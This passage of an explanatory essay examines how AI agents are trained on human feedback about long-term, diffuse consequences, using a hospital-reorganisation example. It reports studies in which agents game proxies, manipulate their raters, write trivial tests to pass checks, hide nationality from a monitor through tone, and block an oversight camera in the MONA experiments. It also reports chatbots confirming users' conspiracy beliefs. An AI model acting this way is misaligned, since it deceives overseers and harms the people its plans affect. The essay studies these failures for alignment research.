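A hospital network that waited for real results would also have only partial hindsight, because it would see the results of only the plan it carried out. Simulation has an advantage here because a world model can run both plans.

### From a shop to a hospital

To use the method on the hospital plans, developers would have a world model simulate three years under each plan, then show the rater both outcomes. This is harder than it was for televisions.

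In the shop, the world model could predict outcomes without anything the chatbot wrote, but it needs the hospital plan as input because the plan causes what happens. Developers could give it only a list of the plan's actions, without the savings table or the arguments, so that the agent can't gain by writing persuasively.

It would not stop the agent from gaining by its choice of actions. The chatbot had to recommend one of three existing products, whereas a planning agent invents its options. If the world model never predicts that a supplier will go out of business, plans that squeeze suppliers will look better than they are. Training will favour those plans even if the agent never writes anything misleading. The world model's forecast has become the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an agent will sacrifice attributes the proxy leaves out.

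Small effects make this worse. Raters prefer Plan B only if they know of at least 21 of Plan A's 30 harms, so most raters could still choose Plan A after a simulation reveals more than half of them.

The length of the simulation matters too. *RLHS* includes a proof that hindsight over N steps comes close to the judgement of someone who sees the whole future, provided that N is large enough. If later effects count for less, the share of the possible difference in value that lies beyond the simulation is at most

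γ^(N+1)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Let each step be a month and γ be 0.95. A simulation of 12 months can then miss up to 51% of the possible difference, and one of 36 months can miss 15%. With γ at 0.99, the figures are 88% and 69%. The proof assumes that what the rater sees within those months is accurate, so it says nothing about a laundry that the world model leaves out.

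The researchers expect that asking a world model one question will not be enough for processes with many stages, and that someone will have to work through the stages.

### Following chains of events

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried this for effects on society. Given a user's request and a draft answer, a language model lists events that could follow if the user acted on the answer, then events that could follow from each of those, and so on. It labels every event with a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time, from days to years. The search stops at a set depth, or when every new event is unlikely.

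Next, the system ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few. For each one, a model names groups of people the event would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes how they would probably react. The original model uses these reactions to revise its answer. Developers can also train the model to prefer the revised answers, so that it no longer needs the search.

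For the hospital plans, this is the first method so far that is designed to look for people outside the conversation. It could find, for example, that if the network switches to a national supplier, the laundry loses its largest customer and forty people lose their jobs as a result. It would then describe the plan from the workers' point of view.

But the ranking handles diffuse consequences poorly. Each of the thirty harms would probably get a "low" for severity, and the system would drop them in favour of one or two dramatic events. It has no step that adds up small effects. Keeping them all would take a lot of computation, because the number of events grows exponentially with the number of steps. If every event leads to four others, there are 1,024 events at the fifth step alone.

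The likelihood labels are also rough. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't model the uncertainty in a chain of events. A chain of five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has only a 33% chance of happening in full.

They tested the method against several others, including a debate in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. GPT-4o-mini did the simulating, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better. The table shows how often it preferred the answer from the simulation method to the one from the debate, on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks:

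| Benchmark | Vicuna 13B: won / lost | GPT-4o-mini: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% / 2% | 99% / 0% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% / 14% | 61% / 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% / 25% | 50% / 39% |

These benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, so a model can do well on them without looking far ahead. The method did best on AdvBench, where requests are short and direct, and worst on WildGuardMix, where many prompts hide the harmful part in a long story. The Vicuna model was also an "uncensored" version, which left plenty of room for improvement.

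To test foresight more directly, Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm if someone acted on the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which cover education, work, community life and relationships. The simulation method improved detection of indirect harm by more than 20%.

However, a language model had also proposed the long-term consequences of each prompt, and people then checked whether its reasoning led to a harm by common-sense standards. The correct answers therefore depend on whether a plausible story exists, and the method itself generates plausible stories. Models wrote the prompts, simulated the events and compared the answers, and nobody checked whether the predicted events happen.

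The only comparison with history uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The researchers described a carmaker that wanted software to recognise an emissions test and adjust the engine to pass it. The model's first answer explained how to do this. After the simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry, the model advised against it. The prompt left out names and dates so that the model wouldn't just remember the case, but the scheme is famous, and a model that had read about it could probably recognise it. Because this is a single, well-known case, it can't show how good the forecasts are.

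The researchers also found that in 71.6% of the errors in the simulated chains, an event didn't follow causally from the ones before it. In the hospital case, this is the most damaging kind of error, because the rater needs to know whether the laundry closes because of Plan A or would have closed anyway.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision. When a user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery, the simulation described the harm to residents and others reasonably well. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

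### Asking the same people again

Developers could avoid simulation errors by asking real users for feedback after those users have acted on an answer. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. It asks people to rate a chatbot conversation as soon as the conversation ends, and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel.

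Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but changes in the other four ratings were not. With five independent tests, at least one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance about 23% of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. The study shows that developers can collect delayed judgements in everyday use, but it is weak evidence about how often those judgements differ from the first ones, and its two-day delay is much shorter than three years.

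*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes building preference datasets that cover longer periods. It also suggests measuring slow changes in users, such as the loss of skills, and including those measurements in the reward.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that immediate approval can be misleading. It used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that a user might be losing touch with reality or with their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

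Some of these users sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Hindsight feedback would have recorded that regret. But Sharma and colleagues also found users who adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed. Someone who still believes the theory has no reason to lower the rating, however long the developers wait to ask.

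### When the plan changes the judge

The main objection to hindsight feedback is that an agent can earn a good judgement by changing the people who will judge it, rather than by bringing about a good outcome.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, gives an extreme example. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Over the next five years, without ever noticing anything going wrong, that person comes to believe that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. If the developers then asked the person about the advertisement, they would say it was an excellent idea.

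Living with the outcome could do little to distort people's feedback in the television experiment, because a set either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whatever its owner believes. It can distort feedback on a hospital plan much more. Suppose Plan A includes a campaign that persuades patients and staff that late blood results are normal and modern. Plan A is actually worse than Plan B by 1.5, but the campaign adds 3 to how good Plan A seems to anyone who has lived through it. About 82% of those people will prefer Plan A, compared with 18% of people who know every effect but never saw the campaign.

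Better simulation doesn't help with this. If the campaign would change people's minds, an accurate world model will predict that they approve, and the agent will get its reward without anyone waiting three years.

Developers also can't simply discard changes of mind. Patients may discover that an hour's delay matters less than they had feared, and a rater should learn from that. But approval alone doesn't show whether people have learned something or been manipulated.

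### Judging a predicted outcome in advance

The report's remedy is to have an AI predict what will happen under each plan, and to have someone who hasn't lived through either future compare the predictions before anyone acts. Making the people in one future easier to please then doesn't raise that future's score.

This is still foresight feedback, because the rater judges before the plan goes ahead. It differs from ordinary preference feedback in what she gets to see:

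| When and what the rater judges | How a bad plan can win |
|---|---|
| Before, from the plan alone | The plan hides its consequences |
| Afterwards, having lived through the outcome | The plan changes what she wants |
| Before, from a predicted outcome | The prediction omits something, or she doesn't understand it |

A short answer to the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes the aim in similar terms. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which produced the 2021 report, and ELK is short for the report's title. ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. When an AI knows something that people don't, it would first have to tell them what they need to know about the consequences. The report is about the unsolved problem of getting an AI to do this honestly, and this part of the report assumes a solution.

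A rater who looks ahead and sees that an advertisement leads her to make paperclips all day would reject it. Most manipulation would be harder to spot, and before watching any advertisements she has no reason to prefer one to another. The report suggests comparing many futures that look equally good to her now. If 999 out of 1,000 advertisements would leave her disliking a world of paperclips and one would leave her loving it, she probably shouldn't trust the version of herself who loves it, even if she doesn't know how the manipulation works.

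The report points out a flaw in a rule against unusual conclusions. If people could think clearly only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad, then sane people would be the exception across all possible atmospheres. The rule would favor the conclusions of the mad majority. The report therefore adds a preference for conditions close to those in which people have lived so far.

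Raters who judge a future from outside may also fail to understand it, a problem that people inside it don't have. A distant future could contain technologies, institutions and ideas that nobody today can assess. For example, the report mentions that people may not yet have the right concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. A confused rater will be tempted to check whether the people in the prediction seem happy, but then she is relying on their judgement again, and the agent can gain by changing it.

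This problem is smaller for a three-year hospital plan, because late blood results, longer drives and lost jobs are familiar enough for a manager to judge today if the forecast includes them. The problem is larger for plans that run longer or change more.

### One day at a time

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report and was first author of the 2017 backflip paper, replies that nobody has to judge a distant future directly. In the report's proposal, a person looks only at what would happen to them over about the next 24 hours and chooses which version of their near-future self they would most trust to make the next decision. That future self then chooses in the same way, and so on. For example, someone in 2028 judges that someone in 2029 is doing well, and someone in 2030 is then answerable to that person in 2029. People later in the chain understand their own time, so they can evaluate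 things that would baffle anyone today.

All of this happens inside the AI's predictions. Predicting in detail what people will eventually want would be hopeless, but the AI mostly needs only to keep them safe and their options open until they have worked it out.

The report acknowledges that small errors can add up along the chain. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that a harmful influence goes unnoticed, the chance of at least one in three years is 67%. People later in the chain might recover from some of these errors. The report also argues that life without AI carries the same risk, because people already make daily choices that shape who they become, and nobody checks the whole path in advance. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it is less reassuring if AI makes the influences stronger or more frequent.

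Reviewing a plan in short steps works better for sudden harms than for gradual ones. If shorter opening hours cause a clinic to lose 1% of its patients each month, reviewers will find little to object to in any one month, but after three years the clinic will have lost about 30% of them. The managers could guard against this by comparing every forecast with the figures from before the plan began, but only if they had counted those patients from the start.

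The chain also begins with whoever the developers ask first. If that person is a hospital manager, every later judge is someone a manager chose, and the laundry's workers have no more say than they had in the original comparison.

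## Asking raters about parts of a plan, or in other forms

A rater may read two complete three-year plans for days and then tell the developers only which one she prefers. The developers could instead ask her about smaller parts of the plans, or let her give feedback in forms other than a choice.

In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued with Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, about whether ranking whole plans could ever teach an AI enough.

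### One acceptable plan in 100 million

Habryka imagined an AI that produces an acceptable plan once in 100 million tries, and a rater who needs ten hours to check each plan. Finding an acceptable plan would take a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which he rounded to 100,000.

Steinhardt replied that this is true only if the rater can't tell one bad plan from another. In practice she would rank the bad plans, and training would move the AI towards the better ones. He gave the example of the backflip robot, which would have struggled to learn if raters had only reported whether it had done a backflip. But they could say which of two failed attempts looked more like one. Habryka agreed that rankings help, but doubted that they would help enough when each evaluation takes ten hours.

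The arithmetic can favour either of them. Picking one plan out of 100 million takes about 27 yes-or-no answers if each answer rules out half of the remaining plans. Steinhardt thought the AI would really need far more information than that, and gave even odds that the amount lay between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, where a bit is one perfectly informative yes-or-no answer. A rater who is right only 55% of the time, as in the earlier example with forty offsetting effects, provides at most 0.007 bits per comparison, so each bit takes at least 138 comparisons. If a comparison takes 20 hours (ten for each plan) and a working year has 2,000 hours, the minimum amount of work is:

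| Information needed | Rater always right | Rater right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 bits | 3 months | 37 years |
| 1,000 bits | 10 years | 1,400 years |
| 100,000 bits | 1,000 years | 140,000 years |

A thousand raters working in parallel could do most of this within a year or two. But if the raters are noisy and the highest estimate is right, the total returns to Habryka's figure. His starting point is also an assumption, and an AI that already writes decent plans would need much less information.

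Rankings also have to favor the attempt that is closer to the goal. Raters can see that half a turn in the air is closer to a backflip than a fall is. But a hospital plan with twenty hidden harms doesn't look any closer to acceptable than one with thirty, and if the more harmful plan has the better savings table, rankings will lead the AI away from good plans.

Habryka also objected that recognising a good answer doesn't provide a way to find one. He listed things that are easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as driving without accidents, writing a novel as good as Harry Potter, or breaking into a computer system. AI systems have since learned to break into computer systems. This supports Steinhardt, who claimed only that recognition is enough for most problems in machine learning, given some engineering work. But both assumed that ten hours would be enough to recognise an acceptable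 plan, which is the least certain step when a plan's consequences are diffuse.

Steinhardt suggested that raters could also mark which part of a plan is unacceptable. Marking the worst of forty effects provides up to 5.3 bits of information, compared with one for a choice between two plans, and it shows the AI what to change.

Comparing the plans part by part can also show more accurately how far one plan leads the other. Suppose again that the two hospital plans differ in forty equally important effects, 21 favouring Plan B and 19 favouring Plan A. Someone divides both plans into ten matching parts with four differences each. Nine parts are tied, and B wins the tenth by three effects to one. With the same illustrative slope as before, 88% of raters prefer B's version of the tenth part, and they split evenly on the others. Adding up the fitted scores for the ten parts gives B a lead of 2,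 which is correct, whereas comparing the whole plans gave it a lead of only 0.19. To put B ahead 95% of the time, the developers need about 31 labels per part, or 310 altogether. That is about as many as for whole plans, but each label takes roughly a tenth of the reading.

Asking raters about parts of a plan works only if each part can be valued separately. Closing a laboratory and cutting clinic hours may each be tolerable, but doing both could leave a town without blood tests. Dividing the plans also doesn't reveal effects that nobody sees or correct biases that all the raters share.

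### Approving, correcting and ranking

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compares several kinds of feedback for teaching a simulated robot to avoid side effects. In one task, the robot crosses a room containing vases. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect, with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, with a penalty of 10. The robot has to learn these penalties from feedback about particular actions.

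| Format | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves or rejects an action | A rejected action is severely harmful |
| Annotated approval | Also says how bad a rejected action is | The harm is as bad as the person said |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and replaces a bad action with a better one | Every other action in that situation is severely harmful |
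| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen action is harmless and the other is severely harmful |

When the robot learned from one format at a time, corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Both kinds of approval needed more feedback and did about equally well. Ranking was less effective alone and worked better when combined with corrections.

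The last column of the table helps explain why. If both actions are safe, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot wrongly infers that the other is harmful. If both are harmful, it wrongly infers that one is safe. If one action in four is harmful, 62.5% of random pairs contain two safe actions or two harmful ones, and the robot learns something false from each of them. With a Bradley-Terry model, the robot would infer only that the chosen action is better than the other, whereas approval feedback directly indicates whether an action is acceptable.

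Anand and Saisubramanian also designed a method that chooses a format for each round of questions, taking into account how much the format has taught the robot, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. They report that it reduced side effects as well as or better than the alternatives they tested. It also made the robot's journeys longer:

| Average cost of reaching the goal | City navigation | Room with vases |
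|---|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Adaptive method | 49.2 | 63.0 |
| Knowing the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 |

In the room with vases, the method raised the cost by 75%, compared with 51% for a robot that knew the true penalties, although the researchers say that their method doesn't substantially affect performance.

In most of the tasks, a formula generated the feedback, and the researchers assumed that feedback is always immediate and accurate. They also defined side effects as immediate. The experiment therefore shows how much an ideal rater could teach in each format. A hospital manager can correct a plan by writing "keep the coastal clinic open", which is more useful than voting for the other plan, but she can't correct the loss of the laundry contract if she doesn't know about it.

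### What it means to prefer one year to another

Raters who compare parts of plans may not all be answering the same question. Suppose one version of the hospital plan spends its first year on new equipment, at a cost of 3, which makes a gain of 10 possible later. Another version earns 1 in its first year and leads to nothing further. A rater who sees only the first year of each could reasonably prefer the one that buys equipment, because of what it makes possible, or the other, because it earned more that year.

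Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe three things that she might be judging:

partial return = sum of the rewards within the part

regret = sum, over its decisions, of (value of the best available choice − value of the choice made)

change in expected return = partial return + best value obtainable afterwards − best value obtainable at the start

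The best value obtainable at the start is −3 + 10 = 7. The three measures then give:

| What the rater judges | Year of investment | Quiet year | Raters choosing investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 1 | 2% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −6 | 99.8% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each measure. Most reward learning, including the 2017 backflip work, assumes that raters judge partial return. If they judge regret instead, the reward model learns that the year of investment is itself worth 6 more than the quiet year, although it is worth 4 less. An agent that adds up the yearly scores will then count the later gain twice, once in the first year and again when it arrives. It might learn to start a new reorganisation every year and never finish one.

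Regret and change in expected return differ only when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the later gain depends on a grant that the network has a 20% chance of winning. Investing is then worth −3 + 2 = −1 on average, so the quiet year is the better decision. If the network wins the grant, a rater who judges decisions still prefers the quiet year, while one who judges prospects prefers the investment. The difference matters for hindsight feedback, which can reward a reckless plan that happened to work.

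Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer the way the formula assumes they do, rather than looking for a formula that fits people better. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In both versions, people's choices moved towards the measure they were shown. Developers can't normally display these numbers, since they would need to know the true rewards already. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two measures, with ten people in each group, and their choices again moved towards the measure they had learned. But when people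 learned the method in one game and applied it in another, only the training in partial return had a clear effect. Those who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but the shift was small enough that it could have been chance. In a version of the game with random tunnels, asking people which path they would prefer to start with moved choices more clearly towards regret. That question was meant to make them judge the change in expected return.

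These groups were small, and the statistical tests appear to treat every answer as independent although each person gave dozens, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Getting people to follow a formula also doesn't guarantee a better reward model. People trained to judge partial return followed it more closely, but the reward functions fitted to their answers performed worse than those fitted to untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to choices that didn't contain enough information to determine the rewards.

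In the experiment with two games, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return. If raters naturally judge whether a decision was wise, they will try to do the same with a year of a hospital plan. The people playing the delivery game knew every rule and could see the whole map, so they could work out where each route led. A rater judging the hospital plan would have to guess what that year's investment would make possible. Questions about immediate outcomes alone would be easier for her to answer, but then the developers would need another way to value the later years.

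### Preferences that go in circles

Even raters who all understand the question in the same way may give answers that no set of scores can represent. Suppose three hospital plans rank as follows, and a rater prefers whichever of two plans is better on more criteria:

| | Savings | Access to care | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Plan Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Plan Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

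A rater might prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle, even when each voter is consistent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons would give all three plans the same score.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, train agents on such preferences directly, without converting them into scores. They call the setting a Markov decision contest. An agent's behaviour is optimal if, on average, no other behaviour beats it in a comparison. For the three plans above, the optimal behaviour is to choose each a third of the time.

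They prove that, under standard conditions, an optimal agent needs to know only its present situation, not how it got there. They also prove that finding the optimal behaviour is in the same broad class of difficulty as the ordinary problem with scores, and they give a simpler method that gradually approaches that behaviour. They tested this method on 13 simulated robotics tasks, most of which could run for 2,048 steps. In 12 of the tasks, it either learned faster than an earlier method or was too close to it to distinguish.

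This removes a mathematical obstacle to using pairwise preferences over long periods, but it doesn't make the preferences more accurate. In the experiments, the preferences came from formulas, and in 11 of the tasks they were simply differences in an ordinary score. The theory also compares individual moments, so a late blood result would count only if the preferences took it into account when it happened. A hospital network that can carry out only one reorganisation gains little from advice to choose among three at random.

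### Judging a tool call before making it

An agent that uses software tools has to decide at each step which call will help most in the end. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that at 49% of the decision points examined, the agent's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. Mistakes were also hard to undo. Going back one step left 95% of failed runs unrecoverable, and going back four steps left 76%.

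They therefore trained a judge to estimate, for each possible call, the chance that the whole task would succeed. It learned from pairs of calls in similar situations, drawn from records of real runs, a simulator, and a language model that predicted what would follow each call. The agent proposed several calls and made the one the judge scored highest. The judge's scores also served as rewards in training. With two small language models on three benchmarks, this raised task success by an average of 9.9 percentage points over the best earlier method.

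The judge had to learn how much better one call was than another, which an ordinary pairwise label doesn't record. Without the training that taught it the size of this difference, average task success in the final tests, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 49.7% to 41.9%. The developers could estimate the difference because many runs had passed through similar situations and each had ended in success or failure. A hospital network doesn't reorganise often enough to provide such records.

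### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Using final results to reward earlier steps can also teach an agent to manipulate the results. Suppose an agent designs a patient survey for the hospital network and later decides which clinics to close. It could send the survey only to patients in the city and then close rural clinics. Limiting the survey would not raise its score by itself, and closing the clinics would normally lower it, but together they produce savings and satisfied respondents. Training on the final score would reinforce both steps.

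Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

where approval is a rater's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, made without seeing what actually follows. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only by steps that look useful to the rater. Designing a biased survey would earn it no credit for the satisfaction scores that come later.

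The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for a program that passed them, but the rewards didn't depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards, and it produced better programs even though its measured reward was lower.

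In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the application barely affected its performance.

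The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still used hidden signals. They think this model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored twice, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent sometimes needed to plan a few steps ahead to succeed. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

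The approval must not depend on the results of the agent's own actions. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues are wary of hindsight feedback. It stopped a chatbot in the television shop from gaining by a single false statement, but over many steps it could reward an agent for arranging in advance how the outcome will look. They would rather have raters judge in advance and use other methods to catch bad individual steps. Hindsight feedback and advance judgment address different errors, so a developer who chooses one gives up some protection against the errors the other addresses.

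### What the rater fails to foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the rater doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A rater judging it in advance would probably have rejected it.

The investment year in the hospital plan shows when this happens. If the rater foresees the gain of 10, that year earns −3 + 10 = 7, and the agent chooses it over the quiet year, which earns 1. If she foresees a gain of only 2, it earns −3 + 2 = −1, and the agent chooses the quiet year. In ordinary training, the agent could have discovered the gain by trying the investment.

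The experiments don't show how much performance would be lost in practice. In all three settings, the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. The researchers expected a real loss in performance on other tasks, and in 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of that time.

MONA also offers no protection when a single step can mislead the rater. A complete hospital plan that she approves or rejects as a whole is a single step. If it has a visible advantage of 3 and hidden harms of 4.5, it scores 3 under either method. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that a rater can evaluate accurately. For diffuse consequences, that unit may be very small, and the earlier example of a clinic that loses 1% of its patients each month shows that a large total loss can go unnoticed when it is spread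 over small steps.

Raters can get help with their estimates. Since the approval is for training, it doesn't have to be quick, and the researchers suggest it could come from prediction markets or research projects. A team could spend weeks studying how much the laundry depends on the hospital, or what happened to suppliers when other hospitals centralised their purchasing. This would be far too slow for every decision, but a reward model could learn from a limited number of careful judgements.

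The agent could also explain its proposal before the rater judges it. This would help her most with steps like the year of investment, where she might otherwise miss the later gain. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can earn approval by being persuasive, as Wen and colleagues' model did. That model's readers could at least check the passage, but a rater who is told that a hospital plan will bring a gain of 10 in its third year can't verify this when she judges the plan.
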